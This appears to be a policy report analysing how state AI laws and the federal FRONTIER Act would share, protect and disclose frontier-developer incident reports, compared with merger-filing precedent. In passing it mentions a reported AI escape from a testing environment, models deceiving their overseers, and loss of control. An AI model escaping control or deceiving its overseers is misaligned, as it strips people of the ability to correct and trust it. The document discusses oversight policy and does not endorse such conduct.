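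In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published by AEI, a Washington think tank, John Bailey argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is sensible, but it works best if the people who will write later rules can learn from the reports, and state legislators would learn little from reports that only the federal government received. California could prevent this without amending SB 53, because designating a federal rule is optional and the Office of Emergency Services could refuse any rule that did not give it copies. Illinois's agency probably could not refuse such a rule, since it has to designate a rule that meets the conditions.

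### Whether a state copy would stay secret

All three laws exempt incident reports from the state's public-records law, but they do not protect a federal report equally well.

California exempts from public records requests a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services pursuant to this section." If a developer files with that office and the office forwards the report to the attorney general, the exemption should still apply, because it covers the report regardless of who holds it. But if CAISI sent its own copy directly to the attorney general, that copy would not have been submitted to the Office of Emergency Services or under SB 53. The state constitution tells courts to read limits on public access narrowly, so a journalist who requested the copy would have a strong argument that the exemption didn't cover it. If CAISI sent the copy to the Office of Emergency Services instead,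 it would still not have been submitted under SB 53. The legislature could fix both problems by extending the exemption to incident reports that any state agency receives from the federal government.

New York's exemption has nearly the same wording, but New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of the federal report under the section that contains the exemption, so that copy should be exempt. The law also protects any report that DIGIT passes to another government office. If CAISI sent a copy directly to New York's attorney general, that copy would have the same problem as in California.

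Illinois exempts every incident report submitted to its emergency management agency or its attorney general, regardless of who submitted it or under which law. Illinois therefore best protects a report sent by a federal agency, although its equivalence clause does not help the state obtain one. The exemption would not cover a copy sent only to the Illinois State Police.

These exemptions also cover the summaries of risk from internal use. New York's exemption refers to assessments under section 1421 of the act, although the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably overlook the mismatch, since developers make the assessments under the safety frameworks that section 1421 requires. None of the exemptions mentions compute reports or training-run reports from a federal agency. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the general exemptions in their public-records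 laws.

The safest general exemption covers records that federal law protects, but the three states word it differently. Illinois exempts information that federal or state law, or a regulation under it, specifically prohibits an agency from disclosing. New York exempts records that a federal or state statute specifically exempts from disclosure. California exempts records whose disclosure federal or state law exempts or prohibits. A secrecy clause that bound everyone holding a report would satisfy all three. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act probably would too, because its ban on disclosure is not limited to federal employees. FOIA's Exemption 4 would not be enough, because it only permits withholding.

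Without a federal secrecy clause, much would depend on the states' exemptions for business information. New York's covers both a company's submission and information derived from it, which should help protect a report the state received from a federal agency. But New York still requires evidence of competitive harm, which FOIA has not required since the Supreme Court decided *Argus Leader*. CAISI might therefore be entitled to withhold a report that DIGIT had to release. The size of a planned cluster would probably meet New York's test, but an account of a model deceiving its overseers might not, because it could bring bad publicity without giving rivals an advantage.

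New York also lets a company ask for this protection when it submits information to a state agency, and the agency must then tell the company before releasing it. A company that filed only with CAISI might never get the chance to ask. Illinois's exemption creates a similar difficulty because it covers trade secrets and commercial information only if the business furnished them under a claim of confidentiality and disclosure would cause competitive harm. Developers would be sensible to write the claim on the federal report itself, so that any copy includes it.

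California's public records law incorporates the privileges in the state's Evidence Code, including one for trade secrets, but has no single exemption for business information. The owner of a trade secret can invoke that privilege unless doing so would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, and a requester might well argue that hiding a dangerous incident would be unjust. Another privilege protects information that a public employee received in confidence. It is absolute if an act of Congress forbids disclosure. Otherwise, a court must weigh the need for secrecy against the need for disclosure.

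California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services also have an exemption for records of their own investigations. This would be useful if the attorney general had requested a federal report to look into a particular incident, but less convincing for a quarterly report on computing clusters that arrived automatically. Finally, either office could argue that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure. Together, these arguments would probably protect most of a technical report, but a company deciding how candid to be in its federal filing would not know in advance which of them a California judge would accept.

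### Sending reports to Washington and to other states

SB 53 already lets California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services send incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government. They must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security before doing so. Illinois has a similar rule for incident reports. CAISI could therefore collect a small number of incident reports without a new federal statute, but it would depend on the states' willingness to share them and would receive only the short accounts submitted on the states' forms.

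California also has a general rule that lets an agency share an exempt record with another government agency without losing the right to withhold it from others, as it normally would after disclosing the record to a member of the public. The receiving agency must agree to treat the record as confidential, and only people authorized in writing by its head can see it. The Office of Emergency Services could use this rule to send an incident report to CAISI, and the attorney general could use it to let the Office of Emergency Services' engineers study a federal report. The rule only preserves existing exemptions, so a confidentiality agreement between the two agencies would not exempt a federal report that had no exemption when it reached California.

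Once CAISI held a state report, FOIA would govern its copy. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information from anyone outside the federal government, including a state agency, so CAISI could probably withhold the commercial parts. The state should still ask for a promise of confidentiality before sending the report, in case a court requires one for the exemption to apply.

SB 53 and the Illinois law list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients. "State agencies" most naturally means the state's own, and neither law mentions sending reports to other states. New York's law is broader, letting DIGIT send incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, without limiting these to New York or federal bodies. Narayan argues that New York could share the reports securely with other states through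 an existing platform for financial regulators, without new legislation.

That proposal would have more effect if New York designated a federal rule, because DIGIT would then receive a copy of every federal incident report from the developers that chose the federal route. It could pass those copies to officials in Texas or Virginia even if Congress had given those states no access. But New York's exemption for reports that DIGIT passes on applies only to New York's public-records law, so DIGIT would need to check what the other state's law protects before sending anything.

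## The FRONTIER Act's offer of reports to state attorneys general

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced as H.R. 9925, would replace the incident reports that developers owe California, New York and Illinois with a single filing to the Commerce Department. Any state's attorney general could ask to receive what developers file. The bill would make a fairly broad range of reports available to attorneys general and let them sue, but it does little to keep a report secret after a state receives it.

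### What developers would report

Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to file risk summaries and hire an auditor to check that it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verifier, a private organization licensed by Commerce that judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.

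| Report | Who must provide it | When | What an attorney general who opts in receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours | The report |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months | The summary |
| Audit report | Large developers | Every year | A redacted copy |
| Assessment | Verifiers of very large developers | At least every six months | A redacted copy, perhaps also the full report |
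| Supplemental report | Verifiers of very large developers | Within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds | Apparently the full report |

An incident report could be as short as the ones states now collect, unless the Under Secretary added questions by regulation. But the bill covers more incidents than the state laws do. Stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody gets hurt, so a state could learn from a federal report about a theft that its own law does not require anyone to report.

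The bill doesn't specifically require companies to report on compute or training runs, so they would not have to tell Commerce how many chips they own or when they plan to start a large training run. The verifiers' assessments come closest to such reports, because verifiers can inspect unredacted records and must judge how well the company monitors and limits its risks, but verifiers would not have to state how much computation a model used.

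Another gap is that the bill requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below it. If one of those models escaped the company's control, the bill would not require a report, so state attorneys general would not receive one.

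When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, described an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, however, developers would file incident reports confidentially, and Congress would get a yearly summary without company names, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general would be among the few outsiders who could read the details.

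### How the opt-in works

Section 4(i) lets state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and the quarterly summaries. Section 5(k) does the same for the verifiers' reports and for referrals, which verifiers make to alert law enforcement to a violation. Section 3(e) lets the Under Secretary write the procedures, including rules for sending the reports securely.

Section 3(e) is the weak point because the Under Secretary "may" write the opt-in procedures but does not have to. Three other sets of regulations are due within 180 days of enactment, but this one has no deadline. Attorneys general can opt in only "pursuant to" the regulations, so an Under Secretary who disliked sharing could prevent it by not issuing any. An attorney general could sue, arguing that Congress had granted access and an official could not cancel it through inaction. That seems a good argument, but the case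 might take years. The bill also sets no deadline for passing reports on to states, so even if a company filed within 72 hours, a state could receive its copy months later.

If the Under Secretary did write the regulations, any state attorney general could opt in, even if the state has no AI law, AI developer or data center. The bill doesn't require an attorney general's office to promise confidentiality or store the reports securely. If all fifty opted in, each theft of model weights would lead to fifty extra copies of a report that might describe how the thief got in.

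The Under Secretary could reduce this risk by using section 4(g)(3), which limits access to incident reports and quarterly summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know." The regulations could, for example, make each attorney general name the people who will read the reports. A less cooperative Under Secretary could use the same requirement as an excuse for delay.

Attorneys general would also receive incident reports from members of the public, because these go through the same federal mechanism. These reports could help an attorney general check a company's account against an employee's, or learn of an incident that the company never reported. But the bill does not protect employees from retaliation, and an employee may hesitate to report to the federal government if dozens of state offices will get a copy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,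 but Requires Critical Changes* complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the act. That is correct about violations themselves, since the mechanism accepts reports of incidents but not complaints that a company has failed to publish its safety framework.

The opt-in does not cover some important material. A developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons can send its report on that model to the Under Secretary alone and postpone publication. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce provisionally halt a model for up to 45 days if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must notify congressional committees within three days but does not have to tell the states. An attorney general who had opted in might still get some warning, because section 5(k) seems broad enough to include a verifier's referral alerting the Secretary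 to such a risk.

### Redacted assessments or full ones

The bill is unclear about how much of a verifier's assessment a state would see. Under section 5(j), the developer must publish a redacted version and send it to the attorneys general who have opted in. The developer can black out trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public. But section 5(k) lets attorneys general receive reports "pursuant to subsections (f) and (i)," and the subsection (f) report is the full one that the verifier gives the Under Secretary.

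Two other provisions suggest that the drafters meant states to have only the redacted version. Section 5(n) gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general, but not the states, access to the full assessment on request. Section 5(j) lets a state attorney general who thinks a redaction is too broad ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. A state attorney general who had the full text would have little need for such a review.

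On the other hand, the Under Secretary, who already has the full report, also receives the redacted copy under section 5(j), so receiving one version doesn't rule out receiving the other. The supplemental reports under subsection (i), which cover models that have become more dangerous than the verifier thought, have no redacted version. Section 5(k) clearly lets states receive these reports, so it seems the states would have to receive them in full unless the Under Secretary devised a way to redact them.

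A cautious Under Secretary would probably send redacted assessments and wait for a state to object. Those would be enough for most purposes, because an attorney general can tell from them whether the verifier found a serious weakness, though not always what it was. Congress should still decide whether states receive redacted or full assessments, since a full one could be among the most useful documents a thief could steal from a state office.

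### The power to sue

An attorney general who opts in can also enforce the act. Section 4(j) lets the attorney general sue for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A developer that filed an incident report ten days late could owe $10 million, well above the maximum under any of the three state laws. Section 5 sets similar penalties for violating the rules on verifiers. An attorney general who does not opt in receives no reports and cannot sue under the act.

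The federal government would keep the upper hand in these cases. Suppose Ohio's attorney general discovers that a company hid a theft of model weights for a month:

- Ohio must notify the US attorney general and the Under Secretary before suing, and give them a copy of the complaint, unless advance notice isn't feasible.
- The US attorney general can intervene in Ohio's case, be heard on any issue, and appeal.
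- If the US attorney general has already sued the company over the same violation, Ohio can't sue while that case is pending.
- If Ohio sues first and the US attorney general sues later, the court must pause Ohio's case on the violations that overlap. Ohio can resume only if the federal case ends in a dismissal without a binding decision on the merits.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act gives states a similar subordinate role. This spares a company from defending the same case twice, but a federal administration friendly to a developer could sue, settle on lenient terms and leave Ohio with no case to pursue. Ohio's attorney general would at least have read the report and, as far as the secrecy rules allowed, could tell the state legislature or Congress that the settlement was too lenient.

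The bill does not limit how state attorneys general may use the reports. They could use an incident report as evidence in a suit under the act, or as a lead for a consumer-protection case under state law, which section 9 mostly leaves in place. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to report little more than the date and why the incident qualifies, and the bill lets them do so until the Under Secretary asks for more.

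### Whether FOIA would open the federal copy

Section 5(r) exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA if the Under Secretary receives them under "this section," meaning section 5, which covers verifiers. The incident reports and quarterly summaries are submitted under section 4, which has no FOIA clause. Developers must also give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of audits and other publications under section 4, so section 5(r) does not exempt these either, although they contain the passages the companies thought too sensitive to publish.

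For section 4 reports, Commerce would have to rely mainly on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. The bill's promise of a confidential channel would help, but a report that a model deceived its overseers may not count as commercial, for the same reasons red-team results were hard to protect in the 2024 proposal. An employee's account of an accident is even harder to classify as commercial, though the personal privacy exemption should protect the employee's name.

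Exemption 3 would be much stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether information is commercial. But the agency must rely on another statute that leaves it no discretion to disclose the information, sets particular criteria for withholding, or identifies particular types of records to withhold. Under the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, any later statute must also specifically cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3). Congress added this condition after years in which exemptions had passed unnoticed in unrelated bills.

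Section 5(r) identifies particular types of records, so it should meet the older part of the test. But it cites "section 552 of title 5," the whole of FOIA, rather than paragraph (b)(3). Under a literal reading of the 2009 act, that citation is insufficient.

A court might honor the exemption anyway, because one Congress can't bind the next and section 5(r) would have almost no effect if the citation defeated the exemption. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about this in cases on the same spending provision, which bars the federal firearms bureau from releasing data that trace guns used in crimes and doesn't cite FOIA. In *Everytown for Gun Safety v. ATF* (2020), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the provision still allowed the bureau to withhold the data, because the 2009 Congress could not dictate a later Congress's wording. In *Center for Investigative Reporting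 v. Department of Justice* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the missing citation defeated the exemption.

Section 5(r) is stronger than the firearms provision because it names FOIA and is plainly meant to create an exemption. It would probably succeed in New York and might well succeed in California. The need-to-know rule in section 4(g)(3) is a weaker candidate for Exemption 3 because it doesn't mention FOIA, and a judge would notice that the drafters wrote an express exemption for section 5 but none for section 4.

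A journalist in the Ninth Circuit could also argue that Commerce lost Exemption 4 for every incident report it sent to an attorney general. Like the statute in *Watkins*, the case about seized counterfeit goods, the opt-in requires disclosure and imposes no restrictions. Written restrictions in the regulations would probably defeat the argument, which is another reason to make the regulations mandatory.

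Congress could easily fix most of these problems by changing "this section" to "this Act" in section 5(r), moving the clause to the end of the bill and adding "(b)(3)" to the citation.

### Whether state law would open the other copies

Fixing the FOIA clause would not protect the copies that states hold, because the bill doesn't override state public-records laws. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't protect those copies either, and the opt-in would authorize Commerce to send the reports despite that act.

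Only Illinois has an exemption that clearly covers an incident report Commerce sends to the state's attorney general. In other states, the attorney general would have to rely on whatever general exemptions exist for investigations, trade secrets or records that federal law protects.

Section 5(r) might help with the last of these, but only for verifiers' reports. New York's courts could accept it as a federal statute that specifically exempts records, but it would not meet Illinois's requirement of a specific prohibition. No comparable clause covers incident reports.

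A confidentiality agreement would not solve the problem. A regulation with the force of law might, if Congress had clearly given the Under Secretary power to issue it. The Under Secretary's authority over the "form, manner, and procedures" of an opt-in is a weak basis for overriding fifty state statutes. Congress would do better to put the override in the bill, as it has for reports on infrastructure and cyberattacks.

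### Attorneys general and the offices that now receive reports

The bill offers reports only to attorneys general. Of the offices that receive incident reports under the three state laws, only Illinois's attorney general could opt in.

Choosing attorneys general makes sense if the main purpose is enforcement. They can go to court, they have experience with confidential evidence, and each state has one, so the Under Secretary would not have to choose among several agencies. But they usually have little reason to employ people who could judge whether a stolen model might help someone attack a water system. Emergency managers would have to respond to such an attack.

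The bill doesn't say whether an attorney general may pass a report on. State law would often allow it, as California's rule on sharing between agencies does. But a careful attorney general who reads the federal need-to-know rule strictly might ask the Under Secretary first, which would take time.

The bill does better for the most urgent incidents. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. That could easily be a state or local police force, which would not have to opt in. But the developer doesn't have to warn the Under Secretary or emergency managers, so police might know about a danger without the state's emergency office knowing.

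An amendment could let each governor name one office to receive the reports alongside the attorney general. California could then choose its Office of Emergency Services, and New York could choose DIGIT. This would add a second copy in each state, but it would go to the people most likely to understand it.

### Whether a state could demand its own copy

A state that distrusted the opt-in might prefer to get its copy of the reports directly from the developer, as New York's law already provides for companies that follow a federal rule. Section 9 of the bill would probably prevent this, because it bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including reporting incidents to any state or other government body.

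Suppose New York passed a law requiring developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report on the day they filed it. New York could argue that the obligation was neither new nor substantive, because the company had already written the report and would only have to send it to one more recipient. The developer would reply that section 9 defines its subject as reporting *to a state*, so it forbids a duty to report to a state. The developer could also point to the opt-in as the route Congress chose, and its case seems stronger than New York's.

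The word "new" is harder to interpret. It might refer only to obligations that states create after the act becomes law, in which case California could keep SB 53 but Texas could not copy it. The ban on *enforcing* state requirements suggests otherwise, since there would be little point in banning enforcement of laws that states could no longer adopt. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan also makes clear that the sponsors intended to displace the three existing laws, although courts give such summaries limited weight.

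Alternatively, "new" might mean anything beyond what the federal act requires, in which case a state could enforce a duty identical to the federal one. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), under a statute that barred state requirements for medical devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. But a duty to send copies to New York would still be new, because the federal act makes developers file only with Commerce. New York's existing copy rule applies when a developer uses a federal report to satisfy the state's reporting duty, so if section 9 ended that duty, the copy rule would no longer apply.

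States would keep some indirect ways to get a report. Section 9 doesn't affect generally applicable laws, so an attorney general could still subpoena a developer's federal filings in an ordinary consumer-protection investigation. It also preserves states' power over their own AI purchases. California could perhaps refuse to buy from any developer that didn't share its federal incident reports, though the developer would argue this was regulation disguised as a purchasing rule.

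A state might even be able to require compute reports. Section 9 covers disclosures about the training and capabilities of an AI model where they relate to catastrophic risk. A report on the size and location of a computing cluster describes hardware rather than a model, and a state could say it wanted the information to plan its electricity supply. A requirement for training-run reports would be much harder to defend, because the section's wording clearly covers them.

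Section 9 also covers more developers than the federal reporting duties do. It protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, while federal incident reports are required only for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. If California tried to require reports on models trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic now recommends for large developers, section 9 would probably block the requirement, even though no federal agency would collect those reports.

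The bill could also create a gap in incident reporting. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the mechanism for incident reports. For up to six months, or longer if Commerce missed the deadline, developers might not have to submit written incident reports to any government. Adding a sentence to keep the state laws in force until the federal mechanism and the opt-in were working would prevent this gap.

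### The June draft and the response to it

The opt-in first appeared in the July bill. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June, let state attorneys general seek injunctions but did not offer them the reports. Its ban on state regulation of AI development was broader than the July bill's, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt the three frontier laws. But the June draft's ban would have expired after three years, while the July bill's is permanent. Under the July bill, states would therefore gain access to federal reports but permanently give up their own incident reporting.

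The recipient of the reports also changed. The June draft would have established CAISI by statute, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, and the reports would go to a new Under Secretary, also appointed by the Secretary. The president appoints and the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, as the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes. The bill also appropriates no money for the office. The Under Secretary would decide how quickly, and on what terms, fifty attorneys general could see the reports.

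LawAI says Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption before persuading Trahan, who was motivated partly by the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model. Many in the industry wanted preemption to avoid complying with different rules in different states, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter."

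On June 16, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. They warned that it would restrict what they could do while AI was advancing quickly. Access to federal reports would address only part of that complaint, because a legislator who learned of a problem from one still could not pass a law requiring developers to disclose more about it.

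Safety advocates were also unhappy with the June draft. One group said it did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the July bill was better but still opposed its preemption of state safeguards.

### The Senate talks and the December bills

The Senate worked on a separate bill. When reporters asked about frontier models in September, John Thune, the majority leader, said "guardrails there make sense to me." President Trump saw no role for Congress in setting such guardrails, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

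The Senate negotiators' draft would have gone further than H.R. 9925 in one respect. It would have made companies responsible for designing safe products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Stan explained that the government could also block the release of some unsafe models, and that a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They had not published a text by mid-September, so state officials could not tell whether they would get any reports in return for losing their own laws.

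In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) wrote that the talks had been the most likely route to legislation in 2026. By September 29 they had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until the lame-duck session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

LegiScan recorded no further action on H.R. 9925 by September. Trahan has since written a revised FRONTIER Act that does not preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined the new version.

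Two other bills appeared at about the same time. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later released a discussion draft. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast developers increase their models' abilities or the resources used to build them. CAISI could hardly enforce a limit on resources without knowing how much computation a company used, so the bill might lead to something like compute reports. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.

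Neither bill would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Democrats take control of Congress in January, and H.R. 9925 will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends. If the next Congress leaves the state laws in place, states can learn of the incidents those laws cover without an opt-in, but they would still need one to see verifiers' assessments and reports of thefts and escapes in which nobody was hurt.

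## Merger filings: federal secrecy and the return of state filings

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes companies report large mergers to the federal government before completing them. Its secrecy clause does not mention the states, and in 1985 two federal appeals courts held that federal officials could not show the reports to state attorneys general, even in confidence. Congress has never changed the clause. Three states have instead passed laws requiring companies to send them copies of the reports.

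### The merger notice and its secrecy clause

A merger is hard to undo once two companies have combined their staff, factories and trade secrets, so Congress wanted the government to examine large mergers in advance. The act, codified as *Premerger notification and waiting period*, requires the companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, then usually wait 30 days before closing the deal. The minimum deal size for reporting in 2026 was $133.9 million, according to Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026).

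A notice consists of a form describing the companies and the deal, plus additional documents such as presentations to the board of directors. A leak could stop the deal, help rivals or let traders profit from nonpublic information.

The secrecy clause, 15 U.S.C. 18a(h), exempts the notices from FOIA. It also provides that "no such information or documentary material may be made public," except where relevant to an administrative or judicial proceeding. The section is not meant to prevent disclosure to Congress.

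The states had reason to expect access to the filings. They could already sue in federal court to stop an unlawful merger, and another part of the 1976 act let their attorneys general seek damages for residents harmed by antitrust violations. That part also required the Justice Department to give them investigative files, though only "to the extent permitted by law."

### Mattox and Lieberman

Early in 1984, Texaco agreed to buy Getty Oil for about $10.1 billion, and Chevron and Gulf filed notice of another large oil merger. The attorneys general of Connecticut, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island asked the FTC for material on the Texaco deal. Jim Mattox, the attorney general of Texas, asked for material on the Chevron deal. Mattox was worried about gasoline sales in some West Texas towns and hoped to use the work of the FTC's petroleum section, which had assigned more than 70 professionals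 to the merger. Texas promised to keep the material confidential except as law enforcement required.

The FTC had shown merger notices to states before. Its general counsels had approved some requests, and two commissioners said the practice had been routine since at least 1979. The Justice Department had always refused. In May 1984 the commission formally considered the question for the first time and voted three to two that the secrecy clause forbade sharing. Texas sued in one court and the other four states in another.

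The states argued that a document shown in confidence to a law-enforcement office has not been "made public," and a federal judge in the District of Connecticut agreed in *Lieberman v. FTC* (1984). A court had read similar words in the FTC Act the same way in *Interco* (1979), a case that later helped agencies resist claims of waiver. Congress wrote *Interco*'s result into the FTC Act in 1980. The FTC may now give a state law-enforcement agency confidential business information collected under the act if that agency certifies that it will keep the information confidential and use it only for law enforcement.

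Texas lost *Mattox v. Federal Trade Commission* in the Fifth Circuit in 1985. The clause expressly allowed disclosure in legal proceedings and to Congress, so the judges concluded that it prohibited every other disclosure. Representative Peter Rodino, one of the act's sponsors, had also told the House that agencies could not choose to release the data "to anyone." As for the FTC Act, the judges noted that Congress had created the FTC partly to inform the public, whereas the merger statute did not authorize the agencies to publish anything. They thought the clause was ambiguous at most and deferred to the two agencies' reading.

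In *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1985), the Second Circuit reversed the Connecticut ruling, although the judges found the question difficult. They declined to defer to the FTC because Congress had put two agencies in charge of the statute. *Lieberman* is therefore the stronger precedent now that the Supreme Court has ended this kind of deference, which it did in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

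The judges noted that Congress had written an exception for itself. "If state officials are not part of the public, neither are members of Congress," they wrote, in which case the exception would have been unnecessary. They relied mainly on the statute's design, which gives only the two federal agencies a role in its short timetable. They doubted that Congress wanted the staffs of fifty attorneys general second-guessing federal decisions and delaying national mergers.

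By this stage the four states wanted only the FTC staff's memos about the Texaco deal, but the Second Circuit treated the memos the same as the companies' filings. A federal agency therefore cannot safely get around a clause like this one by sending states its own analysis of a secret report.

Congressman Rodino had written a letter saying that, as far as he could remember, Congress had not considered whether states could see the notices. The court gave the letter little or no weight. Rodino's memory was probably right, and the states lost access because nobody had thought to address them in the law.

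### Waivers by the companies

The clause restricts the agencies but not the companies, which can waive its protection or give a state a copy of their filing themselves. According to *State Antitrust Merger Enforcement*, most states adopted a Voluntary Pre-Merger Disclosure Compact in 1987, which encouraged companies to send them copies of their federal notices.

Companies often have a good reason to cooperate with a worried state attorney general, because otherwise they may close a deal and then have to defend it in court. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), California sued over a merger that the FTC had approved, and the Supreme Court held that a state could ask a court to break up such a merger. FindLaw's *What Role Should State Attorneys General Have in Clayton Act Premerger Enforcement?* notes that the ruling came despite the language in *Mattox* and *Lieberman* about leaving these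 decisions to the federal agencies.

But an attorney general can't ask for a waiver without knowing about the deal, and states are least likely to know about confidential deals. If negotiating the waiver takes two weeks, nearly half of the usual 30-day waiting period is gone. If the company refuses, most attorneys general can subpoena the notice under state law, but that takes even longer. By the time a state gets the documents, the federal agencies may be close to a settlement.

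### The uniform act

The obvious remedy was for states to require a copy of the federal filing. California legislators considered a bill to do this in 1989, and the Federal Trade Commission (1989) discussed it in a letter to a state senator. A more recent New York bill would have gone much further, lowering the size threshold for reportable deals about tenfold and making companies wait 60 days before closing. The bill alarmed businesses and failed, as did a similar one in Maryland.

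The Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts model statutes for states to adopt, approved a milder alternative in 2024, the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act. McKay's *Request for introduction of the Uniform Antitrust Pre-merger Notification Act* (2025), a letter to the District of Columbia's council, includes the text and the official comments. Under the act, a company that files a federal notice must send a copy to a state's attorney general if:

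- it has its principal place of business in the state; or
- its annual sales there, in the line of business involved in the deal, are at least 20 percent of the federal filing threshold, which came to $26.78 million in 2026.

A company sends its home state both the form and the additional documents. Other states receive only the form, but if they ask for the documents, the company must send them within seven days. For example, if a software company based in Denver agrees to buy a competitor, Colorado receives both without having to ask. If the company sells enough software in Washington, that state receives the form and can then request the documents. The commissioners chose this arrangement to keep attorneys general from receiving too many documents they had no interest in reading.

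The act adds no waiting period and requires no state approval. It also forbids filing fees, because the company has already prepared the documents. A company that fails to file can owe up to $10,000 a day.

Each state that adopts the act has to write its own secrecy rules, because the federal clause evidently does not reliably protect copies that companies send to the states. An attorney general may not disclose the notice, the fact that a company filed it, or the existence of the proposed merger, and the state's public-records law does not apply. The attorney general may disclose this information in relevant legal proceedings, but only under a protective order.

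An attorney general may share the notice only with a state that has adopted the act or an equivalent, with secrecy rules at least as strong. This prevents a copy from reaching a state with a weak records law. The company gets two business days' warning so that it can object. The commissioners hoped the participating states would eventually keep the notices in one secure database, which would leave fewer copies to protect.

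### Adoption, workload and cost

Washington adopted the act first, followed by Colorado and California.

| | Washington | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | April 2025 | June 2025 | February 2026 |
| In force | July 27, 2025 | August 6, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for the copy | Same time as the federal filing | Originally the same time, then one business day later | One business day later |
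| Filing fee | None | None | Modest |
| Maximum penalty per day | $10,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |

The first two dates come from Morgan Lewis' *Mini-HSR Acts Take Effect in Washington and Colorado* (2025), and the third from Cleary Gottlieb's *California Enacts Uniform Antitrust Premerger Notification Act* (2026). Washington also requires copies from health-care providers that do business in the state, regardless of their sales. No fourth state appears to have adopted the act by December 2026. Indiana's Senate passed a version in January, and Paul Weiss listed other bills in New York, Hawaii, West Virginia and the District of Columbia.

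Colorado has already tightened its law with the General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1427*, which was due to take effect on August 12, 2026. The attorney general must provide a secure way to receive and store the notices. Other states must give assurances of confidentiality before they receive a notice, and the company gets five business days' warning instead of two. The attorney general must destroy or return the documents within 120 days of the deal's closing or the end of any related legal proceedings, unless a court or another law requires otherwise.

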